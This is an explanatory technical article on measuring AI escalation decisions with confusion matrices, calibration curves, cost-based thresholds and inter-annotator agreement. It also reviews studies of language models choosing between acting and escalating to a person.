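# Calibration curves, confusion matrices and inter-annotator agreement for evaluating AI escalation decisions

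## Escalation decisions and the three ways to measure them

An escalation decision is an automated system's choice, in a single case, between handling the case itself and passing it to a person, a stronger model or an authority. A coding agent escalates when it asks its user before deleting a directory. A medical chatbot escalates when it sends someone to an emergency department, and a content filter escalates when it holds a post for a human moderator. Blocking an action until someone has reviewed it also counts as escalation.

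The idea of escalating decisions predates language models. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) places it in a line of research that began with classifiers that may abstain ("selective prediction", or classification with a reject option). This research went on to "learning to defer", in which the abstaining system hands the case to an outside expert. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to medicine, saying that control should go to a doctor when a diagnostic network has low confidence.

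A system can make the wrong escalation decision by escalating a case it could have handled or by failing to escalate one that needed a person. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Escalating every case catches all those that need a person but saves no work, while never escalating misses them all. Real systems fall between these extremes, and three tools help to show where. A confusion matrix counts the errors of each kind. A calibration curve compares the system's scores with how often cases at each score really needed escalating. Inter-annotator agreement measures how consistently people label the same cases. The less they agree, the less reliable the error counts are.

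### Counting the errors

A positive case is one that the system ought to escalate. Most systems give each case a score between 0 and 1 and escalate it when the score reaches a threshold. (A language model that follows a written instruction about when to ask has no visible score. An evaluator can still count its errors, but cannot draw a calibration curve without getting a score from somewhere.)

The confusion matrix is a two-by-two table that counts the four possible outcomes of escalation decisions at one threshold. If a case needs escalation (a positive case), escalating it is a true positive (TP), or correct escalation, and not escalating it is a false negative (FN), or miss. If a case does not need escalation, escalating it is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and not escalating it is a true negative (TN), or correct non-escalation.

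Take an invented system that sees 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. The base rate, the share of positive cases among all cases, is 1%. At a threshold of 0.5 the system catches 75 of the 100 and raises 100 false alarms. Subtraction supplies the other cells:

| Threshold 0.5 | Positive cases | Negative cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 75 | 100 | 175 |
| Not escalated | 25 | 9,800 | 9,825 |
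| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of positive cases that the system catches, TP/(TP + FN), here 75/100. Precision is the share of escalated cases that are positive, TP/(TP + FP), here 75/175 or 43%. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that the system escalates, FP/(FP + TN), here 100/9,900 or 1.0%. The false-negative rate is one minus recall.

Changing the threshold changes the confusion matrix. At 0.8, the same system catches 50 positive cases and raises 20 false alarms. At 0.2, it catches 92 positive cases and raises 600 false alarms.

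| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 9,880 | 71% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 9,800 | 43% | 75% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 92 | 600 | 8 | 9,300 | 13% | 92% | 6.1% |

Across the three rows, reviewers get 70, 175 and 692 cases. Coverage, the share of cases the system decides itself, falls from 99.3% to 93.1%.

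A false-positive rate of 1% sounds excellent, yet more than half of the escalations at threshold 0.5 are false alarms. There is no contradiction. The 1% applies to 9,900 cases and the 75% recall applies to only 100. Writing $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $\pi$ for the base rate,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Precision depends on the base rate, even when recall and the false-positive rate stay fixed. With $r=0.75$ and $f=0.0101$, precision is 99% if half of all cases are positive, 89% at a base rate of 10%, 43% at 1% (the case in the table), and 7% at 0.1%. A developer who tests this system on a balanced set and then deploys it where one case in a thousand is positive will therefore see precision fall from 99% to 7%, even if the system behaves exactly as it did in testing. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over from one base rate to another,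 provided the positive cases and the negative cases each look the same as before.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is also misleading when positives are rare. It is 99.3% at threshold 0.8, 98.8% at 0.5 and 93.9% at 0.2. A system that never escalated anything would score 99.0%, higher than the one that catches three quarters of the positive cases. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) describes the same problem in training. When 1% of the examples are positive, a standard learning method tends to predict "negative" for everything. The paper adds that this is often the right thing to do if the only goal is accuracy, so the problem is the choice of goal.

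The third column of counts, misses, is the hardest to measure. Reviewers discover false alarms when they open an escalated case and find nothing wrong, but they discover misses only if somebody also labels cases that the system did not escalate. The 9,308 cases scored below 0.2 include 8 positives, so a random check of 500 of them would find about 0.4 positives on average. Any recall figure for a rare event therefore depends on how the evaluator looked for misses.

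### The calibration curve

The three matrices provide the observed rates for a calibration curve. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 105 escalations, all with scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Of these, 25 are positive, so the true rate of positives in that band is 25/105, or 24%. The same subtraction works for the other bands. The last column shows assumed average scores for each band, which cannot be calculated from the confusion matrices.

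| Score band | Cases | Positive | True rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and above | 70 | 50 | 71% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 105 | 25 | 24% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 517 | 17 | 3.3% | 0.35 |
| below 0.2 | 9,308 | 8 | 0.09% | 0.01 |

A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $s$, the cases with score $s$ turn out positive with frequency $s$:

$$P(\text{positive}\mid \text{score}=s)=s.$$

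The calibration curve, or reliability diagram, plots the true rate against the score, and a perfectly calibrated system's curve lies on the diagonal. Few cases share exactly the same score, so evaluators group cases with similar scores into bins, as above. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the mean score of its bin rather than at the bin's midpoint, which can mislead when scores cluster at one end.

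All four points in the example fall below the diagonal, which means the system is overconfident. Its scores are higher than the actual share of positives, and the gap is widest in the 0.5 to 0.8 band. A reviewer who receives a case scored 0.65 might fairly expect a real problem about two times in three, but will find one about one time in four.

The calibration curve is also uncertain. The top band has only 70 cases, so its observed rate of 71% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 80%. The bottom band has thousands of cases, but its rate depends on finding the 8 positives among them.

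A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows this with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a study of 894 women, its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen malignant case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, was 0.91. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. But a doctor who acted on the reduced probabilities would advise even a woman at extreme risk against advanced surgery.

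Guo and colleagues drew wide attention to overconfidence in 2017, when they compared a small network of 1998 design with a 110-layer one on the same images. The older network's confidence matched its accuracy, while the newer one was more accurate but much too confident. However, Lane cites later work in which a model's structure affected calibration more than its size did, and in which recent models were among the best calibrated. Evaluators therefore need to measure the direction and size of the error in each system, because a calibration curve for an older model is weak evidence about its successor.

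### Two summary numbers and a repair

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. It is the average gap between true rate and mean score, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_b-\bar s_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $N$ the number of all cases, $\bar y_b$ the true rate in the bin and $\bar s_b$ the mean score. In the example the gaps are 0.19, 0.41, 0.32 and 0.01 from the top band down. The ECE comes to 0.03.

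The system is not well calibrated, despite its low ECE. The bottom band holds 93% of the cases and has almost no gap, so it hides the gaps in the bands where the escalation decisions happen. Lane lists seven weaknesses of ECE, and two of them matter a good deal for escalation. When most probabilities are small, the ECE is small too, even if the scores are wrong by a factor of ten. A useless system can also get a perfect ECE. If every one of the 10,000 cases gets a score of 0.01, the ECE is exactly zero, though the scores don't distinguish any case from another. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin (0.41 here), does expose the problem in the middle of the range, but it is unstable when bins are small. For rare positives, the curve itself, with the number of cases in each bin, is more useful than either number.

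The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between the score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. Unlike ECE, it depends on how well a system separates the cases as well as on how well it is calibrated. If every score in the example equals the mean of its band, the Brier score is 0.0131. The useless system that answers 0.01 every time gets a better score, 0.0099.

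Lane explains this odd result by decomposing the Brier score into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared miscalibration, which is 0.0073 in the example. Resolution measures how far the true rates in the bands differ from the overall 1%, and is 0.0041. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is 0.0099. The system separates the cases, but its overconfidence raises the Brier score by more than the separation lowers it.

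Recalibration removes most of that penalty. It passes each raw score through a fitted function that returns a more accurate probability, without changing the underlying model. The simplest method, histogram binning, replaces every score in a band with the band's true rate, so 0.65 becomes 0.24 and 0.35 becomes 0.033. In the example this lowers the Brier score to 0.0058, well below the score for the constant answer. Isotonic regression is similar but determines the bands from the data, with the constraint that the output never falls as the score rises. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, $q=\sigma(az+b)$, where $z$ is the model's raw output before conversion to a probability, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted. Temperature scaling is a one-parameter version of Platt scaling, and Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most of their datasets.

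All of these methods need labelled cases that the model did not train on, and they assume that future cases will come from the same population. The 0.0058 above is optimistic because the example fits and tests the correction on the same 10,000 cases. Recalibration adds no information about which cases are positive. A smooth correction such as Platt scaling keeps the cases in the same order, so the same confusion matrices are available before and after. Recalibration does make the scores more accurate as probabilities, which matters when someone has to choose a threshold deliberately.

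### The price of a false alarm and of a miss

Let a false alarm cost $c_{FP}$ and a miss $c_{FN}$, in any common unit, and let correct decisions cost nothing. A case has a true probability $p$ of being positive. Escalating it costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ on average, because the escalation is a false alarm with probability $1-p$. Keeping it costs $p\,c_{FN}$. Escalation is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP}<p\,c_{FN},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

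The standard reference for this rule is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Elkan points out that, under this rule, it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may do well to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Now suppose that a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 20. The cut is 1/21, or 4.8%, and a case that is 94% likely to be harmless should still go to a person. The calibration curve converts this cut into a threshold. In the two upper bands the true rates are 71% and 24%, far above 4.8%, so those cases should go up. In the band from 0.2 to 0.5 the rate is 3.3%, and there the system should keep the cases. Of the three thresholds, 0.5 is the best. The total costs confirm it, while some popular statistics point elsewhere:

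| Threshold | False alarms × 1 | Misses × 20 | Total cost | Accuracy | F1 | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 99.3% | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 500 | 600 | 98.8% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 600 | 160 | 760 | 93.9% | 0.23 | 0.86 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the Youden index is recall minus the false-positive rate. Accuracy and F1 both favour the 0.8 threshold, which has the highest cost of the three, while the Youden index favours 0.2. Each measure either has a cost ratio built in or has no consistent one. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking systems by accuracy treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. According to Van Calster and colleagues, maximising the Youden index implicitly puts the cut at the base rate, which in the example would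 mean that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They reject F1, the only one of the 32 measures they reviewed that fails both of their tests for a good measure. They recommend net benefit instead, which subtracts the false alarms, weighted by the odds at the cut, from the correct escalations. At odds of 1 to 20, the three thresholds score 49, 70 and 62 per 10,000 cases, which ranks them in the same order as their costs do.

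A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is often enough to choose a threshold, which helps because nobody knows that ratio to within a factor of two. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 25 more cases and adds 80 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it again to 0.2 catches 17 more cases but adds 500 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 29 times as bad. So 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds for any ratio between about 3 and 29. A finer curve might well put the ideal threshold a little under 0.5, since the true rate near the top of the 0.2 to 0.5 band is probably higher than the band's average.

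Applying the 4.8% to the raw scores, however, would be a serious mistake. It would escalate every case with a score above 0.048, including all 517 cases in the band whose true rate is too low. If the true rate falls as the score falls, the total cost would exceed the 760 for the lowest threshold in the table. Flores and colleagues state as a theorem that the best threshold equals the relative cost if the model is calibrated.

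An evaluator can choose a threshold without first calibrating the model, by trying many on labelled data and keeping the one with the lowest total error, weighted by how serious each kind of error is. Ling and Sheng note that this needs only a good ranking. Flores and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that picking the best threshold for a poorly calibrated model amounts to recalibrating it. Some designers instead fix a tolerable error rate and choose a threshold that keeps to it with a statistical guarantee. A threshold found by search, though, holds for only one set of error weights and one base rate. For this reason, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities (2025)* argues for using the full curve. With a calibrated system, the operator can work out how to move the threshold when the weights or the mix of cases change, whereas a score calibrated only at the current threshold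 may be very unreliable at others.

Elkan proved that when only the share of positives changes, the odds for a true probability are multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. If the base rate in the example falls from 1% to 0.1%, the true rate falls from 24% to 3% in the 0.5 to 0.8 band and from 71% to 20% in the top band. The scores and costs are unchanged, but only the top band now exceeds 4.8%, so the best of the three thresholds becomes 0.8.

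People who know the consequences have to set the relative costs of misses and false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues insist that a medical threshold must be justified on medical grounds. For ADNEX, clinicians often use 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour that gets one. Discussions with clinicians in several countries produced a range from 5% to 40%, or from 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one down to 1.5, and statistics can't narrow that range. The Brier score equals the average loss over all possible cost ratios, weighted equally. If a miss is 10 to 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the relevant thresholds run from 2% to 9%, and most of what the Brier score averages over is irrelevant. Flores and colleagues, who explain this property of the score, propose a version that averages only over the plausible range.

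A correct escalation usually takes a reviewer's time too. Assigning a cost of 1 to every review, necessary or not, and 21 to every miss gives the same cutoff of 1/21, because the rule depends only on the difference in cost between catching and missing a positive case. Elkan warns that people who write down costs by feel tend to measure them from different baselines. In a well-known loan dataset, for example, the cost to the bank is 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

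The other refinement allows for mistakes by whoever receives the case. Shaikh considers a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one, which is right with probability $q$. Escalating incurs a loss of $\gamma$, and a wrong answer incurs a loss of $L$. Once the small model has finished its own work, escalating has the lower expected loss if the small model's probability of being wrong exceeds $(1-q)+\gamma/L$. With $\gamma=1$, $L=21$ and a faultless stronger model, this threshold is the familiar 4.8%. If the stronger model errs in 10% of cases, the threshold roughly triples, to 14.8%. Shaikh also derives a bound on the excess loss from escalating at the wrong moments, which depends on how badly calibrated the small model's estimate of its own success is. The evidence from real models is slight so far (a single-author preprint that tested one pair of small coding models and confirmed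 two of three predictions), but the threshold follows from the arithmetic alone.

### Agreement between annotators

Every count so far depends on 100 of the 10,000 cases being positive. That figure comes from the reference labels, the human labels treated as the right answers. One or more annotators assign each label, and two annotators who read the same case may disagree about whether it needed escalating.

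Suppose two annotators label 1,000 cases. They agree on "escalate" for 40 cases and on "do not escalate" for 900. They disagree on the remaining 60, where each annotator escalates 30 cases that the other does not, so each escalates 70 in total. Raw agreement, the share of cases that both annotators label the same way, is 940/1,000, or 94%.

That figure owes most of its height to the easy cases. Two annotators who paid no attention, and marked 7% of cases "escalate" at random, would agree on "escalate" with probability 0.07 × 0.07 and on "do not" with probability 0.93 × 0.93. Together that makes 87%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance from chance to full agreement the annotators have covered:

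$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.94-0.87}{1-0.87}=0.54,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. (The fraction uses the unrounded 0.8698.) Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to read in terms of disagreement. The two annotators disagree on 6% of cases, where random labelling would have them disagree on 13%, so nearly half of the chance disagreement is still there.

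Agreement on the positive label is more informative for escalation. It is the number of cases both annotators escalated divided by the average number escalated per annotator, which here is 40/70, or 57%. Agreement on "do not escalate" is 900/930, or 97%. Vanbelle and colleagues show that raw agreement is an average of these two figures, weighted by how often the annotators use each label, here 7% and 93%. When positives are rare, raw agreement therefore depends almost entirely on the negatives, and it can stay high even if annotators rarely agree on which cases to escalate.

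Changing the mix of cases shows the cause. If the annotators still disagree on 60 cases but agree on 470 escalations and 470 non-escalations, raw agreement is still 94%, but kappa rises to 0.88 and agreement on the escalate label is also 94%. If instead one annotator escalates 60 cases and the other escalates none, raw agreement is again 94%, but kappa and agreement on the escalate label are both zero. Reporting only "94% agreement" does not distinguish between any of these results.

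Kappa also reveals little about whether disagreements run mostly in one direction. Suppose that all 60 disputed cases had gone the same way, so that one annotator escalated 100 cases and the other escalated only 40 of those. Kappa would stay at about 0.54 and agreement on the escalate label at 57%, but the two situations call for different remedies. With an even split, the annotators see different cases as serious, whereas with a one-sided split they may rank the cases alike and differ only in where they draw the line, which a clearer written criterion might fix. Comparing how many cases each annotator escalated distinguishes the two situations. In an example used by Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians read the same 20 fetal heart traces, and the number each called abnormal ranged from 6 to 12.

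Evaluators often use Krippendorff's alpha when there are more than two annotators or when some annotators haven't labelled every case. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and reassigned at random. With two annotators and many cases, it is nearly the same as kappa, and in the example it is also 0.54.

Agreement on the positive label has the same formula as F1, so the second example can be read as a confusion matrix. If we treat one annotator's labels as the right answers and the other annotator as the system, the system has a recall of 57%, a precision of 57% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) shows by simulation that a classifier can do better against such labels than the second annotator does.

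## Eight language models that choose between acting and asking

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight language models predict whether a lender would approve a loan, then choose whether to act on the prediction or pass the application to a person. They compared these choices with the ones that would minimize loss. A positive case here is one where the model's prediction is wrong.

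### The act-or-ask rule

The cost model has two prices. Escalating costs $c_\ell$, the labour of the person who takes over, whether or not the model's prediction was right. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and $c_w$ if it is wrong, where $c_w>c_\ell$ (otherwise asking would never pay). If the prediction is right with probability $p$, acting costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average. The agent should therefore act when

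$$(1-p)\,c_w\le c_\ell,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\ge\tau^*=1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

The paper's first theorem states that $\tau^*$ is the only threshold that minimises expected cost for a perfectly calibrated agent. The agent escalates when its chance of being right is below $\tau^*$. The threshold is $\tau^*=1-1/R$, where $R=c_w/c_\ell$ is the cost ratio, so it is 75% at a ratio of 4 and 98% at a ratio of 50.

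The earlier rule for false alarms and misses gives the same answer only if the cost of a miss is reduced by the cost of the review needed to catch it, which makes it 3 here instead of 4. Using the full 4 gives a threshold of 80%, which is 5 points too high. At a ratio of 2, the same mistake makes the threshold 17 points too high.

The second theorem concerns an agent whose estimate is always off by the same amount, $\hat p=p+\mu$. Such an agent effectively uses the threshold $\tau^*-\mu$, and its expected cost rises with the size of $\mu$ in either direction. Suppose asking costs 1 and a wrong action costs 4, which puts $\tau^*$ at 75%. An agent that is overconfident by 10 points acts on a case with a true probability of 65%, because it estimates 75%. Acting costs 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 on average, against 1 for asking. An agent that is underconfident by 10 points still asks when the true probability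 is almost 85%. Asking costs 1, while acting would cost about 0.6 on average.

The loss is smaller than that in most cases, because the true probability lies closer to the threshold or the bias doesn't change the decision. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, a bias of 10 points adds 0.04 per case to an unavoidable loss of 0.75. A bias of 20 points adds 0.16, so doubling the bias quadruples the added loss. Both theorems also assume that some cases lie near the threshold. If no case has a true probability between 70% and 80%, every threshold in that range gives the same loss, and a bias of 4 points is harmless.

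The rule assumes that the human reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, Shaikh's correction would lower the threshold at a ratio of 4 from 75% to 65%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju avoid this complication by defining the right answer as whatever the human decided.

### Four records of human decisions

The cases come from four large datasets. Depending on the dataset, the model predicts whether a guest will cancel a hotel booking (119,390 bookings), whether a lender will approve a loan application (a sample of 20,000, half of them approved), whether crowd workers will label a Wikipedia comment toxic (159,686 comments), or which of two films a user will rate higher, given five of that user's earlier ratings. The hotel data fit the cost model least well because the right answer is what the guest later did, which a hotel clerk would not know either. In a side check, the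 researchers gave six of the models moral dilemmas about whom a driverless car should save, and the models escalated between 68% and 100% of these cases.

Each trial has two steps in one conversation. The model first reads the scenario, explains its prediction in a sentence and commits to one of two answers. It then sees that prediction and chooses whether to implement it or escalate.

In most trials the scenario comes with what the researchers call a signal, a sentence that reports how often a simple statistical rule holds for cases of this kind. For a loan applicant, the signal might be that lenders approved 91% of applications with a credit score above 700. The signal separates two abilities that an escalation decision normally mixes together, estimating a probability and acting sensibly on it. (The 91% describes the rule, so it matches the model's own chance of being right only if the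 model predicts what the rule predicts.)

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju sampled 250 scenarios for each condition, or 50 when they let the model reason at length. The standard error of an escalation rate near 50% is therefore about 3 percentage points in the ordinary runs and 7 in the long-reasoning runs.

### Implicit thresholds

The baseline prompts don't mention costs, so each model's choices depend on its default trade-off. To measure this, the researchers plotted each model's escalation rate against its predictive accuracy, which gives an escalation curve. They fitted a straight line to the points from all four datasets and found the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation, which they call the implicit threshold, $p^*$. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio at which that threshold would be the right one, $1/(1-p^*)$.

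| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |

Every model escalated less as accuracy rose, but escalation levels varied widely between models, and neither size nor family predicted them. An operator who only replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini would go from a system that treats an error as 11 times as bad as asking a question to one that treats it as about twice as bad.

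A threshold above 100% is impossible as a probability and comes from extending the fitted line. Suppose a model escalates 95% of cases at 60% accuracy and 80% of cases at 90% accuracy. The line falls by half a percentage point for each point of accuracy, so it reaches 50% escalation at 150% accuracy. An operator can conclude only that the model would usually escalate even when it was certain to be right.

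The crossing point also doesn't show how steep the curve is. A model whose escalation rate drifts from 60% down to 40% can have the same implicit threshold as one that switches from always asking to always acting, although the first decides almost at random. Several of the measured curves rise and fall instead of sloping steadily down. The implicit threshold can rank models from bold to cautious, but an operator setting a policy needs the whole curve.

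### Self-estimated accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the signal, so the model had to rely on its own estimate of how likely it was to be right. They inferred that estimate from how often the model escalated. If a model escalates 30% of cases without a signal, and it also escalated 30% when the signal was 85%, they take its self-estimated accuracy to be 85%.

By this measure, 201 of 304 model-condition pairs (66%) were overconfident. The models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while their average true accuracy was between 75% and 80%. A model's confidence was largely independent of how often it escalated. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, escalated most cases despite having the highest average self-estimate.

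The method assumes that a model applies the same rule with and without a signal, which nobody has checked. It also magnifies sampling error where the curve is flat. On a line as shallow as the one in the 150% example, an error of 3 points in the escalation rate becomes an error of 6 points in the self-estimate.

GPT-5-mini estimates its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, because its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel. In single conditions, its errors range from a 38-point underestimate on loan applications to a 27-point overestimate on toxic comments. Errors in either direction can raise costs. Suppose a wrong action costs four times as much as asking. A model that is right 90% of the time but underestimates itself by 38 points will ask, at a cost of 1, when acting would cost 0.4 on average. A model that is right 60% of the time but overestimates itself by 27 points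 will act, at an average cost of 1.6, when asking would cost 1.

### What miscalibration costs, and a retracted bound

The theorem about constant bias can't price errors like these, because they change sign from one domain to the next. Shaikh's bound on the excess loss can. Let $L$ be the cost of a wrong answer, $p$ the true probability of being right and $\hat p$ the estimate. The extra cost of deciding by $\hat p$ instead of $p$ at the same threshold is

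$$\text{extra cost}\le L\;\mathbb{E}\,|p-\hat p|,$$

provided that the threshold lies where acting and escalating cost the same. The absolute value stops opposite errors from cancelling. Two equally common conditions with errors of −38 and +27 points have an average bias of only −5.5 points but an average absolute error of 32.5. The bound is only a ceiling, and often a high one. In the earlier example with evenly spread probabilities and a constant bias of 10 points, it allows an extra cost of 0.4 per case, ten times the actual 0.04.

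An earlier draft claimed this bound for every threshold. Shaikh retracts the claim and gives a counterexample. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and escalating costs 0.25 in total, so that the correct threshold is 75%, but the system uses 50%. In one case the true probability is 49% and the estimate is 51%. The system acts, at an expected cost of 0.51, where the true probability would have led it to escalate for 0.25. The loss is 0.26, but the old bound allowed only 0.02. The corrected version adds a second term:

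$$\text{extra cost}\le L\;\mathbb{E}\,|p-\hat p|+|g(\tau)|\;P(D),$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the difference in cost between the two actions at the threshold $\tau$, and $D$ is the event that $p$ and $\hat p$ fall on opposite sides of it. In the counterexample $g(0.5)$ is 0.25, which brings the bound to 0.27.

Shaikh concludes from this that developers should measure and repair calibration before they tune thresholds, because thresholds "cannot compensate for a miscalibrated posterior" (the posterior is the estimate $\hat p$). This is too strong as a general claim. An operator can correct a constant overconfidence of 10 points by moving the threshold on the reported scale from 75% to 85%. Thresholds could also correct GPT-5-mini, though each kind of case would need a different adjustment. The counterexample is even evidence against the claim, since a badly placed threshold lost 0.26 there despite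 an almost perfect estimate.

The claim does hold for predictions that are confidently wrong. Shaikh simulated these by giving some of the cases that would fail the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of the failing cases looked successful, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37% even though the system needed more help. Neither a new threshold nor recalibration can identify those cases; that takes better evidence. Shaikh's prediction that the method's advantage shrinks as calibration gets worse is the only one that the test on real models left out.

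Shaikh recommends the Brier score over ECE for checking an estimate. At the correct threshold, the extra loss is at most $L$ times the square root of the gap between the estimate's Brier score and the best score achievable with the same evidence.

### Can prompts or training move the threshold?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to get two of the models to follow the optimal policy for a cost ratio of 4, which is to escalate when accuracy is below 75% and act otherwise. One intervention added a sentence saying that a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating. Another let the model reason for longer before answering. The table gives the share of choices that matched the optimal policy.

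| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, stated costs and longer reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The two interventions together helped both models. Stating the costs on its own had no effect on Qwen3.5-9B but gained GPT-5-mini 11 points, although the paper's introduction says that it has no effect. The first row is also an unfair baseline, because the models had not been given the ratio of 4. Comparing the second row with the fourth is fairer, and it still shows a gain from longer reasoning of 15 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 11 for GPT-5-mini.

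These percentages count all wrong choices equally. Acting at an accuracy of 74% wastes 0.04 and acting at 55% wastes 0.8, so two models with the same score could waste very different amounts.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples, did far better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy figure from the signal, work out the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The trained model matched the optimal policy in 98.3% to 100% of choices, across cost ratios from 2 to 50 and three ways of stating the costs. It scored 100% on the film dataset, which the researchers had left out of the training.

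The 100% score shows that the model can do the arithmetic. When the researchers removed the signal, the score fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans, and the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates how well the model judges individual cases. A model that assumes 80% accuracy for every case will act at cost ratios of 2 and 4 and ask at 8, 10, 20 and 50. Because true accuracy is mostly near 75% to 80%, those choices are usually right at five of the six ratios, regardless of the case. The ratio of 4 is the most informative test because its threshold of 75% falls among the actual accuracies, and there the model matched the optimal policy in only 48% to 68% of choices. To get the 100% score, an operator has to supply a trustworthy accuracy figure for each kind of case, which requires labelled past cases and a calibration curve.

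Training seems to be harder where no such figure is available. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model of similar size, to answer or abstain on factual questions according to a threshold in the prompt. The model did not follow new thresholds consistently. A version trained at four thresholds instead of two answered less as the threshold rose, but it still failed the test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions often departed from the rule it was trained on.

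### Newer models and longer tasks

Most of the eight models are small or old. Mixtral 8x7B dates from 2023, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano are smaller versions of GPT-5, a 2025 model. Nobody has repeated the experiment on the leading models of late 2026, but several related studies cover models newer than these eight.

The closest study is *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Its models could answer an exam question or abstain, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a stated penalty $\lambda$ for a wrong answer. The best confidence threshold for answering is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is the act-or-ask rule with $R=1+\lambda$. Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, and ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, kept answering almost every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports the same result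 for 11 frontier models, whose abstention rates stayed near zero as the penalty rose from 1 to 100.

GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick hardly ever abstained when Wang and colleagues tested them on exam questions, but both had implicit thresholds above 90% when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju offered them a person to escalate to. The threshold therefore depends on the prompt and the task as well as the model, and it is misleading to treat it as a fixed property of the model, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju do. Moon found that wording had a large effect on 12 versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than a percentage point.

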